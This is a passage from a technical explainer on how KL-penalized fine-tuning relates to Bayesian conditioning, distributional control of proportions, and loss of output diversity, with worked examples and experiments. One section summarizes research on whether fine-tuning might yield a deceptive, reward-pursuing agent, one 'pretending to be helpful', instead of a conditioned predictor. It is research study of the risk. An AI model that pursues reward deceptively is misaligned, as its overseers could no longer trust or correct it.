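The tilt's variation distance from p* is 1 − μ, and the forward KL, KL(p*‖p_β), is −log μ. At β = 0.5 these are about 0.12 and 0.13. As β approaches 0, μ approaches 1, so both shrink to zero and the tilt converges to p*. The reverse KL, KL(p_β‖p*), is infinite at every positive β, because the tilt gives D and E some probability and p* gives them none.

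The limit is different from setting β to 0. With no penalty, every fully acceptable distribution earns an average reward of 1, so a model that always writes A ties with p*. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of p*, but the advantage is slight when β is small. At β = 0.01, the objective is only 0.016 higher for p* than for the model that always writes A. A later section covers how this affects real training, where the model can't reach the tilt exactly.

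### Graded rewards change the ratios

Suppose the reward is instead the score itself, which is 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the five outputs. The tilt then multiplies the probability ratio of any two outputs by exp(score difference/β). At β = 0.1, the 0.2 difference between A and B gives a factor of e², or about 7.4, so A goes from 0.45 times as likely as B to 3.4 times as likely.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E |
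|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Filtered distribution | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Tilt, β = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.150 | 0.335 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Tilt, β = 0.02 | 0.988 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | about 0 | about 0 |

No value of β gives the filtered distribution. At β = 1, the acceptable outputs are still close to their original proportions, but D and E have 38% of the probability. At β = 0.1, D and E have almost none, but B has fallen from the most likely acceptable output to the least likely. As β goes to 0, the probability of A goes to 1.

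As β approaches zero, the tilt converges to the base model conditioned on the outputs with the highest reward. With a pass/fail reward, these are the acceptable outputs, which all tie. A graded reward rarely produces ties at the top, so usually only one output remains. Lowering β then works much like raising a filter's threshold until a single output passes, and the model ends up writing that output even if it scored highest only because of a glitch in the judge.

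A developer may want to shift probability towards higher scores. If the goal is only to exclude bad outputs, the developer can apply the threshold first and use b(y) as the reward, but this makes the training signal sparser. At a pass rate of 0.5%, 199 of every 200 samples from the base model get a reward of zero, whether they are near misses or gibberish.

### What is the reward evidence of?

In the filter, the evidence is simply that the output passed. In KL-penalized training, the likelihood is exp(r(y)/β), and it isn't obvious what observation has that probability.

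The match with Bayesian conditioning is clearest when the reward is the log of a probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of the log probability that a text is non-offensive. At β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, so the tilt is the base model conditioned on the output being non-offensive. The resampling loop produces the same distribution when an inconsistent rater approves each output with that probability.

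Other values of β change the amount of evidence. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two raters had approved the output independently, and β = 0.1 corresponds to ten approvals. For the earlier rater, who approves A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, the ratio of A to B is 0.45 in the base model, 0.68 at β = 1, 1.02 at β = 0.5 and about 26 at β = 0.1. If all ten approvals come from one classifier, they aren't independent, and the update counts the same evidence ten times.

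Most reward models do not output log-probabilities of approval. Typically, the difference between two of their scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one text to the other. The probability that y beats a rival y′ is then:

exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

If the rival scores far above anything the model writes, the first term in the denominator is negligible and the probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). The tilt at β = 1 therefore corresponds to observing that a person preferred the output to a text that scores far higher, and β = 0.1 corresponds to observing ten such preferences. The mathematics is correct, but nobody has made these observations, which are invented to match the reward.

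The probability of even an invented event cannot exceed 1. If the reward has an upper bound, subtracting that bound from every reward makes them all zero or negative, so their exponentials can serve as probabilities. The subtraction doesn't change the tilt, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are renormalized. If the reward has no upper bound, no such event exists, because the new probabilities can exceed any fixed multiple of the old ones, which violates Diaconis and Zabell's condition for conditioning on an event.

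The tilt may not exist either. Suppose a base model writes texts of n tokens with probability 1/2^n, and the reward is n. A model that always writes n tokens has a KL divergence of n log 2 from the base model, so at β = 1 its objective is n − 0.69n = 0.31n, which grows with n and has no maximum. At β = 2, the penalty is strong enough for the tilt to exist, but no event corresponds to the tilt.

A cap on length would restore the upper bound, but the result still wouldn't be sensible. With a cap of 1,000 tokens and β = 1, about 95% of the tilt's probability falls on texts of at least 991 tokens.

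Because rewards correspond to log-probabilities, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that developers ask people how probable it is that an output has some yes-or-no property, and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Where this is impossible, they suggest at least bounding the reward to limit how far the update can go. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update can change the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

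### Are fine-tuned models conditioned predictors?

The result so far concerns an ideal optimum. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether real fine-tuned models resemble it. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text, and define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback yields a predictor that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution. They worry that it could instead yield an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. The difference matters to them because developers could make a conditioned predictor safe by choosing its condition carefully, but changing the condition would not stop an agent from pursuing its own objective.

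Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. In the first, the course of training strongly influences the final model. A pretrained model needs some machinery for planning and optimization in order to predict people who plan. Fine-tuning for helpfulness might first lead the model to predict a helpful agent, then remove everything except that agent's optimization process, which the model would use to choose outputs directly.

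In the second case, the path training takes matters little, and training tends to produce the simplest model that earns high reward. A fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. If "a helpful assistant of the right sort" takes a lot of information to describe, a simpler solution might be an agent that has some goal of its own and works out during training what will be rewarded.

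Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis more likely to hold in the first case, because training starts from a model that is already a predictor. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning, or adding a KL penalty, could also force the model to keep its general ability to predict. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice.

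The result fixes the probabilities of outputs on the training prompts, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is a conditioned predictor, because two models can have the same output probabilities and compute them differently. An agent that produced acceptable outputs in the right proportions during training would also reach the maximum of J, yet it could behave differently from a conditioned predictor on new prompts. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) holds that this kind of training implements conditioning in the limit. He describes the hypothesis that real fine-tuned models are best seen as conditional models as a stronger claim.

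Even if a fine-tuned model is a conditioned predictor, it may not be clear from the reward which condition it implements. Hubinger and colleagues give an easy case, in which the reward is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. The condition is then that a cat is in the frame. A reward for images that people find beautiful is harder to interpret. The model could learn to predict a more beautiful world, the taste of a particular rater, or the work of someone who wants that rater's approval. Training on helpfulness could likewise condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The tilt is unique for any prompt whose rewards are known, but the candidate conditions give different predictions on prompts that training did not cover.

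The evidence that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is inconclusive. They cite experiments in which an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward at a given divergence from the base model, but not the true reward. They take this as a sign that stopping training early may restrain a model about as well as a penalty does, though they doubt that the formal result extends to early stopping. They also note, as evidence against the hypothesis, that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect others that are equally good, which would not happen at the ideal optimum.

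A more recent proposal applies conditioning to characters instead of outputs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches language models to simulate many characters, including an assistant, and that later training elicits and refines this Assistant character without changing the basic picture. On their view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and characters who would have responded that way become more probable.

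Updating the probabilities of characters is also Bayesian, but it leads to a different distribution from the filter's. Suppose a base model writes half its replies as a careful character, whose replies are acceptable 90% of the time, and half as a careless one, whose replies are acceptable 30% of the time. The filter returns only acceptable replies, and a quarter of them come from the careless character. Suppose training instead treats acceptable replies as evidence about which character the Assistant is. The careful character's probability rises to 75% after one such reply and 99.6% after five. New replies are then acceptable about 90% of the time, rather than always, and almost none of them, acceptable or not, come from the careless character.

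## How does conditioning extend to requirements on proportions?

Suppose a developer wants half of a model's biographies to be about women. No single biography can meet or violate that requirement, so an acceptability filter has nothing to check. Rewarding every biography about a woman doesn't help either, because it pushes the share towards 100%.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat requirements on proportions and the filter's requirement on each output as one problem. Every constraint fixes the average of some feature φ(y) over the model's outputs. A pointwise constraint sets the average of a yes/no feature to 1, so every output must have the feature. A distributional constraint sets some other average, such as 0.5 for "is about a woman". The target is whichever distribution q with the required averages is closest to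 the base model π0, as measured by KL(q‖π0).

### The closest distribution with the right averages

If all the constraints are distributional, the solution normally has one weight λ per feature:

p(y) = π0(y) exp(λ1 φ1(y) + … + λk φk(y)) / Z_λ

Z_λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof follows the one for the filtered distribution. For any distribution q whose features have the required averages μ1, …, μk:

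KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p) + λ1 μ1 + … + λk μk − log Z_λ

As before, only KL(q‖p) depends on the choice of q, so the closest distribution is p itself.

A pointwise constraint requires a feature's average to be exactly 1, which no finite weight can achieve if the base model sometimes produces outputs without the feature. The general solution therefore has an extra factor, which is zero for every output that no distribution meeting the constraints could produce. If all the constraints are pointwise, this factor is b(y). Every feature equals 1 on the remaining outputs, so the exponential is constant and cancels, leaving the filtered distribution π0(y) b(y) / Z.

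The distributional solution is also an exponential tilt, with the weighted sum of features as the reward and β = 1. The developer chooses the share of outputs with a given feature and solves for the weight that produces it, whereas in KL-penalized fine-tuning the developer chooses the penalty strength and accepts whatever share results.

### Moving a share from 20% to 50%

Suppose 20% of the base model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%. The solution multiplies the probability of every biography about a woman by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and that of every other biography by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The first factor is four times the second, so λ = log 4, or about 1.39. The professions in this table are illustrative.

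| Biography | Base model | Factor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, scientist | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Woman, athlete | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Man, scientist | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Man, athlete | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

An athlete remains nine times as likely as a scientist among the women and three times as likely among the men. Only the total probability of each group changes, so this is Jeffrey's rule with both totals set to 0.5.

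Jeffrey's rule applies to a single grouping of the outputs. If the constraints concern overlapping features, such as gender and profession, the exponential formula still gives an answer, but measures of closeness other than KL divergence may give a different one.

Fixing one proportion can shift others. The share of scientists in the table falls from 22% to 17.5%, because few of the women the base model generates are scientists. Women are still only 29% of the scientists.

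A developer might instead want only scientists, half of them women. This combines a pointwise constraint with a distributional one. Khalifa and colleagues show that constraints can be added in stages, each time moving to the closest distribution that meets all of them so far. The developer can therefore filter for scientists first, which leaves 9% women, and then rebalance the remaining outputs to 50%. Rebalancing first and filtering second gives 29% women. Similarly, a toxicity filter applied after rebalancing will change the proportion of women if it rejects outputs about women and men at different rates.

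### Why this is not conditioning each output on an event

A filter preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs it keeps. The rebalanced distribution keeps every biography but changes the ratios between the groups, so filtering for a set of acceptable biographies could not produce it.

A resampling loop can still produce it by tossing a biased coin. The loop accepts every biography about a woman, and each of the others with probability 1/4. It therefore accepts 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of draws, and half of those are about women. This counts as conditioning on an event that includes the coin toss, by Diaconis and Zabell's theorem.

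But the right bias for the coin depends on the base model's proportions. If only 10% of the biographies were about women, the probability would have to be 1/9 instead of 1/4. The bias therefore has to be reset whenever the base model or the mix of prompts changes, whereas a filter can evaluate each output independently of the others.

### Fitting the weights

For one yes/no feature, the weight λ comes from the formula that gave 1/β for KL-penalized training on a pass/fail reward, with the feature's share in the base model replacing the pass rate. With several features there is usually no such formula, so Khalifa and colleagues search for the weights. They draw outputs from the base model, count each in proportion to exp(λ1 φ1(y) + … + λk φk(y)), and compute the weighted average of every feature. This estimates the averages under the tilted distribution without sampling from it. They then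 adjust λ1, …, λk by gradient descent until the estimates are close to the required values.

In the experiments, the search used 20,000 outputs and stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01. With a single required proportion, the result could therefore be off by up to ten percentage points before training began.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, find the weights by maximizing a concave function, which has no false peaks where the search could get stuck:

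λ1 μ1 + … + λk μk − log (average of exp(λ1 φ1(y) + … + λk φk(y)) over the samples)

In simulations with 100,000 samples, usually no reweighting of the samples gave all the required averages once there were more than about 30 constraints. Another of their methods uses no weights and instead fine-tunes the model directly to minimize the squared gap between its averages and the required ones, plus a KL penalty. This removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, but it moved the model further from the base model than necessary.

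### Distributional policy gradient

The weights define the target, but generating from it quickly requires a trained model. To train one, Khalifa and colleagues adapt distributional policy gradient, a method that Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019).

The method reduces the forward KL, KL(p‖π). With plenty of samples from the target p, this would be ordinary training on text, which makes each sample more likely under the model π. Samples from p are hard to get, so the method draws from the model and corrects for the difference:

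1. Draw an output y from the current model π.
2. Compute the ratio p(y)/π(y).
3. Adjust the network to make y more likely, by an amount proportional to the ratio.

If the model produces an output half as often as it should, the adjustment is doubled each time that output appears. On average, the adjustments equal those from training on samples from p.

Subtracting 1 from every ratio leaves the average adjustment unchanged. The result is positive for outputs that become more likely, negative for those that become less likely, and zero once the model matches the target. Suppose the target is the filtered distribution from the five-output example, which gives A 0.20, B 0.44 and C 0.36. The model currently gives A 0.40, B 0.22 and C 0.18, and divides the rest between D and E. The ratio minus 1 is then −0.5 for A, +1 for B and C, and −1 for D and E. A becomes less likely even though it is acceptable,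 because the model already produces it too often, whereas a plain reward for acceptability would treat A, B and C alike.

At first the program can compute only P(y), which is the target p(y) before division by its normalizing constant. This hardly matters for training steps, because the constant changes only their size. But the program needs the constant to measure the distance from the target. The constant is the average of P(y)/q(y) over outputs drawn from q, where q can be any distribution that can produce everything in the target. When the target is a filter and q is the base model, the ratio is b(y), so the estimate is the share of samples that pass. Each batch gives an estimate that is correct on average, and Khalifa and colleagues keep a running average over all batches.

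Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting the method to converge when they sampled from the constantly changing model, so they sampled from a frozen copy, called the proposal, and used its probabilities in the ratio. They replaced the proposal with the current model only when the current model did better on held-out data. They tested this on random 30-digit binary strings that had to contain a fixed pattern, a task where sampling from the target is feasible. On average, the resulting model's cross-entropy on test strings was within about 2% of that of a model trained on samples from the target.

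Khalifa and colleagues have no held-out data from the target, so they estimate forward KL and replace the proposal with the current model when the model's estimate is lower. Replacing the proposal matters most for rare features. If one output in 10,000 contains the required word, a round of 20,480 samples from the base model has about two usable ones. Once 10% of the proposal's outputs contain the word, a round has about 2,000. In tests on three words, training was much slower with a fixed proposal, and the gap was wider for rarer words.

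### Words, topics and sentiment on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues ran their experiments on the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model from a much earlier generation. They imposed 17 pointwise constraints, one at a time. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to label the text a certain way, for instance as "very positive" or as clickbait.

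They compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Rewarding the feature alone satisfied the constraint soonest, but the model drifted far from GPT-2 and wrote strings such as "performance performance performance". Rewarding P(y) made the model repeat a few sentences. In the "very positive" test, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of journalism. Rewarding the feature with a KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional control did, but training was less stable and the outputs were less varied. Two sentences made up 80% of its samples in the "very positive" test.

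Distributional control came closest to the filtered distribution, stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall. The comparison somewhat favours it because it used 2,048 samples per training step, while the other methods used 256. Many of its outputs still lacked the required feature when training stopped.

To test whether the training method caused the gap, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on filtered samples. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained on 4,100 of them, holding out the other 500. The model with the lowest loss on the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its outputs. Further training raised the share, but the model began to memorize its training texts. So the gap isn't specific to distributional policy gradient, though 4,100 texts is a small training set. GUARD later closed the gap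 by filtering the outputs of a model trained this way.

### Balancing biographies

For the distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They used word lists to identify professions and counted pronouns to identify biographies of women. By that count, only 7.4% of the biographies the model generated were about women. The four profession targets in the table applied at the same time, and each of the last four rows is a separate hybrid experiment.

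| Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 7.4% | about 36% |
| 40% art | about 10% | 31.6% |
| 40% science | 1.5% | about 20% |
| 10% business and politics | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% sports | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All sports, 50% women | 17.5%, 7.4% | 92.9%, 31.9% |
| All art, 50% women | 11.4%, 7.4% | 88.6%, 36.6% |
| All business and politics, 50% women | 10.1%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 37.7% |
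| All science, 50% women | 1.2%, 7.4% | 74.7%, 28.8% |

Every share moved in the right direction, but the shares that had to rise all fell short of their targets. In the hybrid experiments, the shortfall was larger for professions that were rarer to begin with. The loose stopping rule for the weights could explain part of the shortfall for women, but not the 20-point shortfall for science.

For the single constraint on women, the coin-tossing loop would have done better than training. It would return every biography about a woman and about 8% of the others, so exactly 50% of the returned biographies would be about women. This would take an average of about seven draws per returned biography. The loop would need only about 1.4 draws if it sampled from the trained model, but the ratios within each group would then come from that model. Training is more attractive when the required outputs are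 very rare or when the developer needs very many of them.

The target also depends on what the feature measures, just as a filter depends on its judge. One generated biography describes its subject as an "American actress" and then uses "he", but the pronoun rule has to assign it to one group.

### Other ways to measure the distance

Distributional policy gradient reduces the forward KL divergence, but other divergences can be used with the same target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) give a general formula that covers many of them in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Each divergence turns the ratio p(y)/π(y) into a different reward. The rewards in the table are shifted to be zero when the ratio is 1, except under total variation distance, where the reward jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as the ratio passes 1.

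| Divergence | Target never produces y | Ratio of 0.01 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | minus infinity | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Variation distance | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Its reward grows slowly when the model underproduces an output and has a floor when the model overproduces one. Under the forward KL, one rare sample can dominate a batch. The reverse KL can't be used with the filtered distribution because it is infinite for any model that samples from its full vocabulary.

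Go and colleagues compared divergences for training GPT-2 on four single-word constraints. Training on the forward KL gave the worst results, even when measured by the forward KL. They attribute this to noisy rewards, although larger batches did not close the gap. The reverse KL usually satisfied the constraints best but produced less varied outputs, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced the two well in all their comparisons. On a sentiment task, the ranking stayed much the same as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In later work on proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of divergences that runs between the forward and reverse KL.

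Go and colleagues also tested a graded feature, a classifier's score for how respectful a text is toward a religious group. Texts about Muslims averaged 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the average for texts about Christians. Training raised the ratio of the two averages from 0.68 to 0.80, closing a little over a third of the gap. Variation distance did poorly because the model started close to the target, and a reward of plus or minus 0.5 is large and noisy when the true differences are small.

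### Proportions for each prompt

These GPT-2 experiments mostly set proportions for a model that writes without a prompt. In his thesis, Korbak extends the method to prompted models by giving each prompt its own target. He applies it to translation, summarization and code generation. Go and colleagues used the same approach for news summaries. A summary was acceptable if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appeared in the article. Training increased the share of named entities that came from the article. It also made the summaries more similar to human-written ones, even though the human-written summaries were not used in training.

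Smith and colleagues balanced gender separately for each profession in children's stories by the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-IT. When its stories began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", the lawyer was female only 18% of the time. Asking the model for male and female characters with equal probability helped, but a substantial imbalance remained. Their method that fits weights first did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the base model. Their direct method left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but moved the model further from the base model.

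They then tried six professions that were not in the training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. The constraints don't cover such prompts, so the result depends on how the network generalizes.

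## Why do models trained towards the filtered distribution still lose diversity?

With a pass/fail reward and a weak KL penalty, the ideal result of fine-tuning is very close to the filtered distribution p*, but real models trained this way often give far less varied answers. The objective may not single out p*. Even when it does, the network may be unable to represent p*, or training may not reach it.

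### Without a penalty, all perfect models tie

Some developers drop the KL penalty when an exact verifier supplies the reward. Every distribution that produces only acceptable outputs then earns the same reward, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy of pass/fail rewards. The course of training determines which of these distributions the model learns.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* why training tends to end at a narrow distribution. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which draws a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All correct outputs in a group get the same reinforcement, but a correct output that is twice as likely turns up twice as often, so it gets twice as much reinforcement overall. This widens the gap in probability for the next round.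 An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, and whenever it is missing, it tends to lose probability to the outputs that were reinforced.

The five-output example shows how strong this effect is even without sampling luck. Give the model one adjustable number per output, its logit, and convert the logits to probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and renormalizing. If training follows the exact average gradient of the pass rate, the logit of an acceptable output rises at a rate proportional to

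π(y) × (1 − current pass rate)

so the likelier acceptable outputs pull ahead for as long as some outputs still fail.

| | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Training, pass rate 94% | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Training, pass rate 99% | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Filtered distribution | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |

A ends with less probability than it had in the base model, although it always passes the filter. With further training, B's share approaches 1. This happens because the gradient lowers the reciprocal of each acceptable output's weight (its exponentiated logit) by the same amount. The reciprocals start at 10 for A, 4.5 for B and 5.6 for C, so B's reaches zero first and its weight grows without limit.

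Lochab and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulated task with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. GRPO concentrated on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all three were equally likely at the start, chance imbalances in the samples determined which one it favored.

### A small penalty favours the pass rate over the proportions

Any KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of p*. That helps only if the network can represent p*, or something near it. Otherwise the outcome depends on how the objective ranks the imperfect models within reach. For two models π and π′ with pass rates μ and μ′, the difference in the penalized objective is

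J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′‖π0) − KL(π‖π0)]

As β shrinks, the second term fades and the model with the higher pass rate wins, however badly it distorts the proportions.

Dymetman illustrates this with two models. The leaky model from the first section follows p* except for the 7% it gives to D and E. The concentrated model gives 88% to C, 5% each to A and B, and 1% each to D and E. The table also includes the model that always writes A, and p* for comparison.

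| Model | Pass rate | Variation distance from p* | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.03 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.917 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.968 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.931 | 0.977 |
| p* | 1 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.993 |

p* scores highest in every column. If p* is out of reach, the best of the other three is the leaky model at β = 0.1, the concentrated one at 0.03 and the one that always writes A at 0.01. A developer who lowers β in order to bring the target closer to p* may therefore push the trained model further away from it.

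Dymetman argues that language models are in this position. To write one fixed answer, a model only has to learn which token comes next at each point in that answer. To match p*, it has to get the probabilities right at every point where outputs branch, and Kim and colleagues proved that for some filters no fast model can do this. A model can therefore reach a high pass rate most easily by concentrating on a few outputs. Dymetman concludes that a small β drives such models to collapse, but he calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. The formula above is exact, but the claim about which models are easy to reach rests on observation.

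### Twenty-seven sequences

Dymetman tests the prediction on a model so small that everything can be computed exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and every output is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its last token equals its first, so nine of the 27 are valid. The base model conditions each token on all the earlier ones and has a pass rate of about 0.35.

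The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It picks the last token without access to the first, so it can't represent p*. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent on the penalized objective at a range of penalties. The base model has an entropy of about 3.1 nats, and p* has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
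| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At 1/β = 5, the model puts 97% of its probability on three sequences that it can produce by copying the previous token. The other six valid sequences have about 49% of the probability under p*, but the model gives them almost none. At the weakest penalties, the model's variation distance from p* is about 0.67, while the best bigram model Dymetman could find had a distance of 0.37. He found the same pattern when he repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated base models.

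Variation distance is slow to show the loss of diversity. It first falls as probability moves from invalid to valid sequences, and rises only once that move is nearly complete. The forward KL rises throughout, to about 6.3, because it increases as soon as valid sequences start to disappear.

The mismatch between the bigram model and p* explains only part of the collapse. If two different first tokens can lead to the same middle token, the bigram model will sometimes produce the wrong last token. A bigram model whose outputs are always valid must therefore reach each middle token from only one first token, so it can produce at most three sequences. A model that spreads its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions earns the same reward as one that always writes 000, but has a lower KL divergence from the base model, so it scores higher at every β. The further collapse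 from three sequences to one must therefore come from gradient ascent failing to find the best bigram model.

Dymetman's other experiment supports this interpretation. He repeated the training with a model class that does contain p*, and the model still collapsed at small β. Early in training, raising the pass rate improved the objective so steeply that the model moved towards a single output before the penalty could restore the proportions. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. So a larger network wouldn't necessarily prevent collapse, and reducing β gradually might help even with a network that can't match p*.

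Training on the forward KL avoids the collapse, but the resulting model passes the filter barely more often than the base model. The bigram model with the smallest forward KL from p* has a divergence of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model, and a pass rate of 0.39. In this tiny model class, a developer has to choose between validity and coverage.

### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

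The simplest way to train on the forward KL is to run the resampling loop, save the accepted outputs and fine-tune the model on them. Written out, the divergence is

KL(p*‖π) = Σ p*(y) log p*(y) − Σ p*(y) log π(y)

Training can't change the first sum. The second is the average log-probability that the model assigns to samples from p*. Accepted outputs are samples from p*, so ordinary fine-tuning on them maximizes this average. A thousand draws from the five-output base model would give roughly 100 copies of A, 220 of B and 180 of C, and the model that fits them best gives A, B and C the same proportions as p*.

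Kruszewski and colleagues note two practical drawbacks of fine-tuning on a saved set of filtered samples, compared with distributional policy gradient. All the samples come from the base model, so many fail the filter. The saved set is also finite, so the model can memorize it, as happened when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on filtered texts. In addition, the model is never trained on acceptable outputs that are too rare to appear in the set.

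Neither method removes bad outputs reliably, because the forward KL barely penalizes a small leak.

### Divergences between the forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues therefore train on α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL as α approaches 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. The target is p* throughout. In their version of distributional policy gradient, each sampled output earns

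(p*(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

capped at 10 so that one rare sample can't dominate. The table gives this reward for an unacceptable output and for acceptable ones that the model produces ten times too often or ten times too rarely.

| α | Unacceptable | Ten times too common | Ten times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.90 | 9 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.82 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.68 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | −1 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

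When α is low, the model gains a lot of reward by restoring a neglected answer. At α = 0.999, all acceptable outputs get practically the same reward, so the method is effectively a plain pass/fail reward, which doesn't favor a model that produces many different acceptable outputs over one that produces only a few.

They also prove an identity that separates the two ways a model can miss p*. If m is the trained model's pass rate and D_α is the divergence from p*, then

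D_α(model) = (1 − m^α) / [α(1 − α)] + m^α × D_α(the model's acceptable outputs, renormalized)

The first term measures the leak, and the second measures the distortion among acceptable outputs. Only the first grows without bound as α approaches 1. The concentrated model becomes closer to p* than the leaky model only when α is close to 1. At α = 0.9, the divergence is 0.70 for the leaky model and 0.84 for the concentrated one, but at α = 0.99 it is 7.0 for the leaky model and 2.6 for the concentrated one.

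### Proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, holding out 200 for testing. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@256 here is the share of problems solved at least once. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas and theorems used in the proofs.

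| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems solved, of 200 | Entropy of lemmas used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.16 |
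| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 163 | 2.85 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty was far more reliable on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts and eventually solved 11 more problems. GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but in 256 attempts it never solved some hard problems that the base model had rarely solved. With α = 0.25, only three problems were lost this way. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

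α = 0.25 has the highest pass@256 of all the models tested, but its lead over the base model is four problems. Neighbouring settings give an idea of the noise: between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 the count drops by nine, more than such a small change should cause. The trade-off between precision and coverage is clear across the whole range. The exact ranking near the top is not. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the benefit only for this one task and base model.

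The GRPO run with β = 0.1 also weakens the case that the reverse KL itself causes the loss of diversity. That run optimized a reverse KL but still solved 174 problems, about as many as the low-α models, with similar precision. Much of the loss in the unpenalized run may come from the missing penalty.

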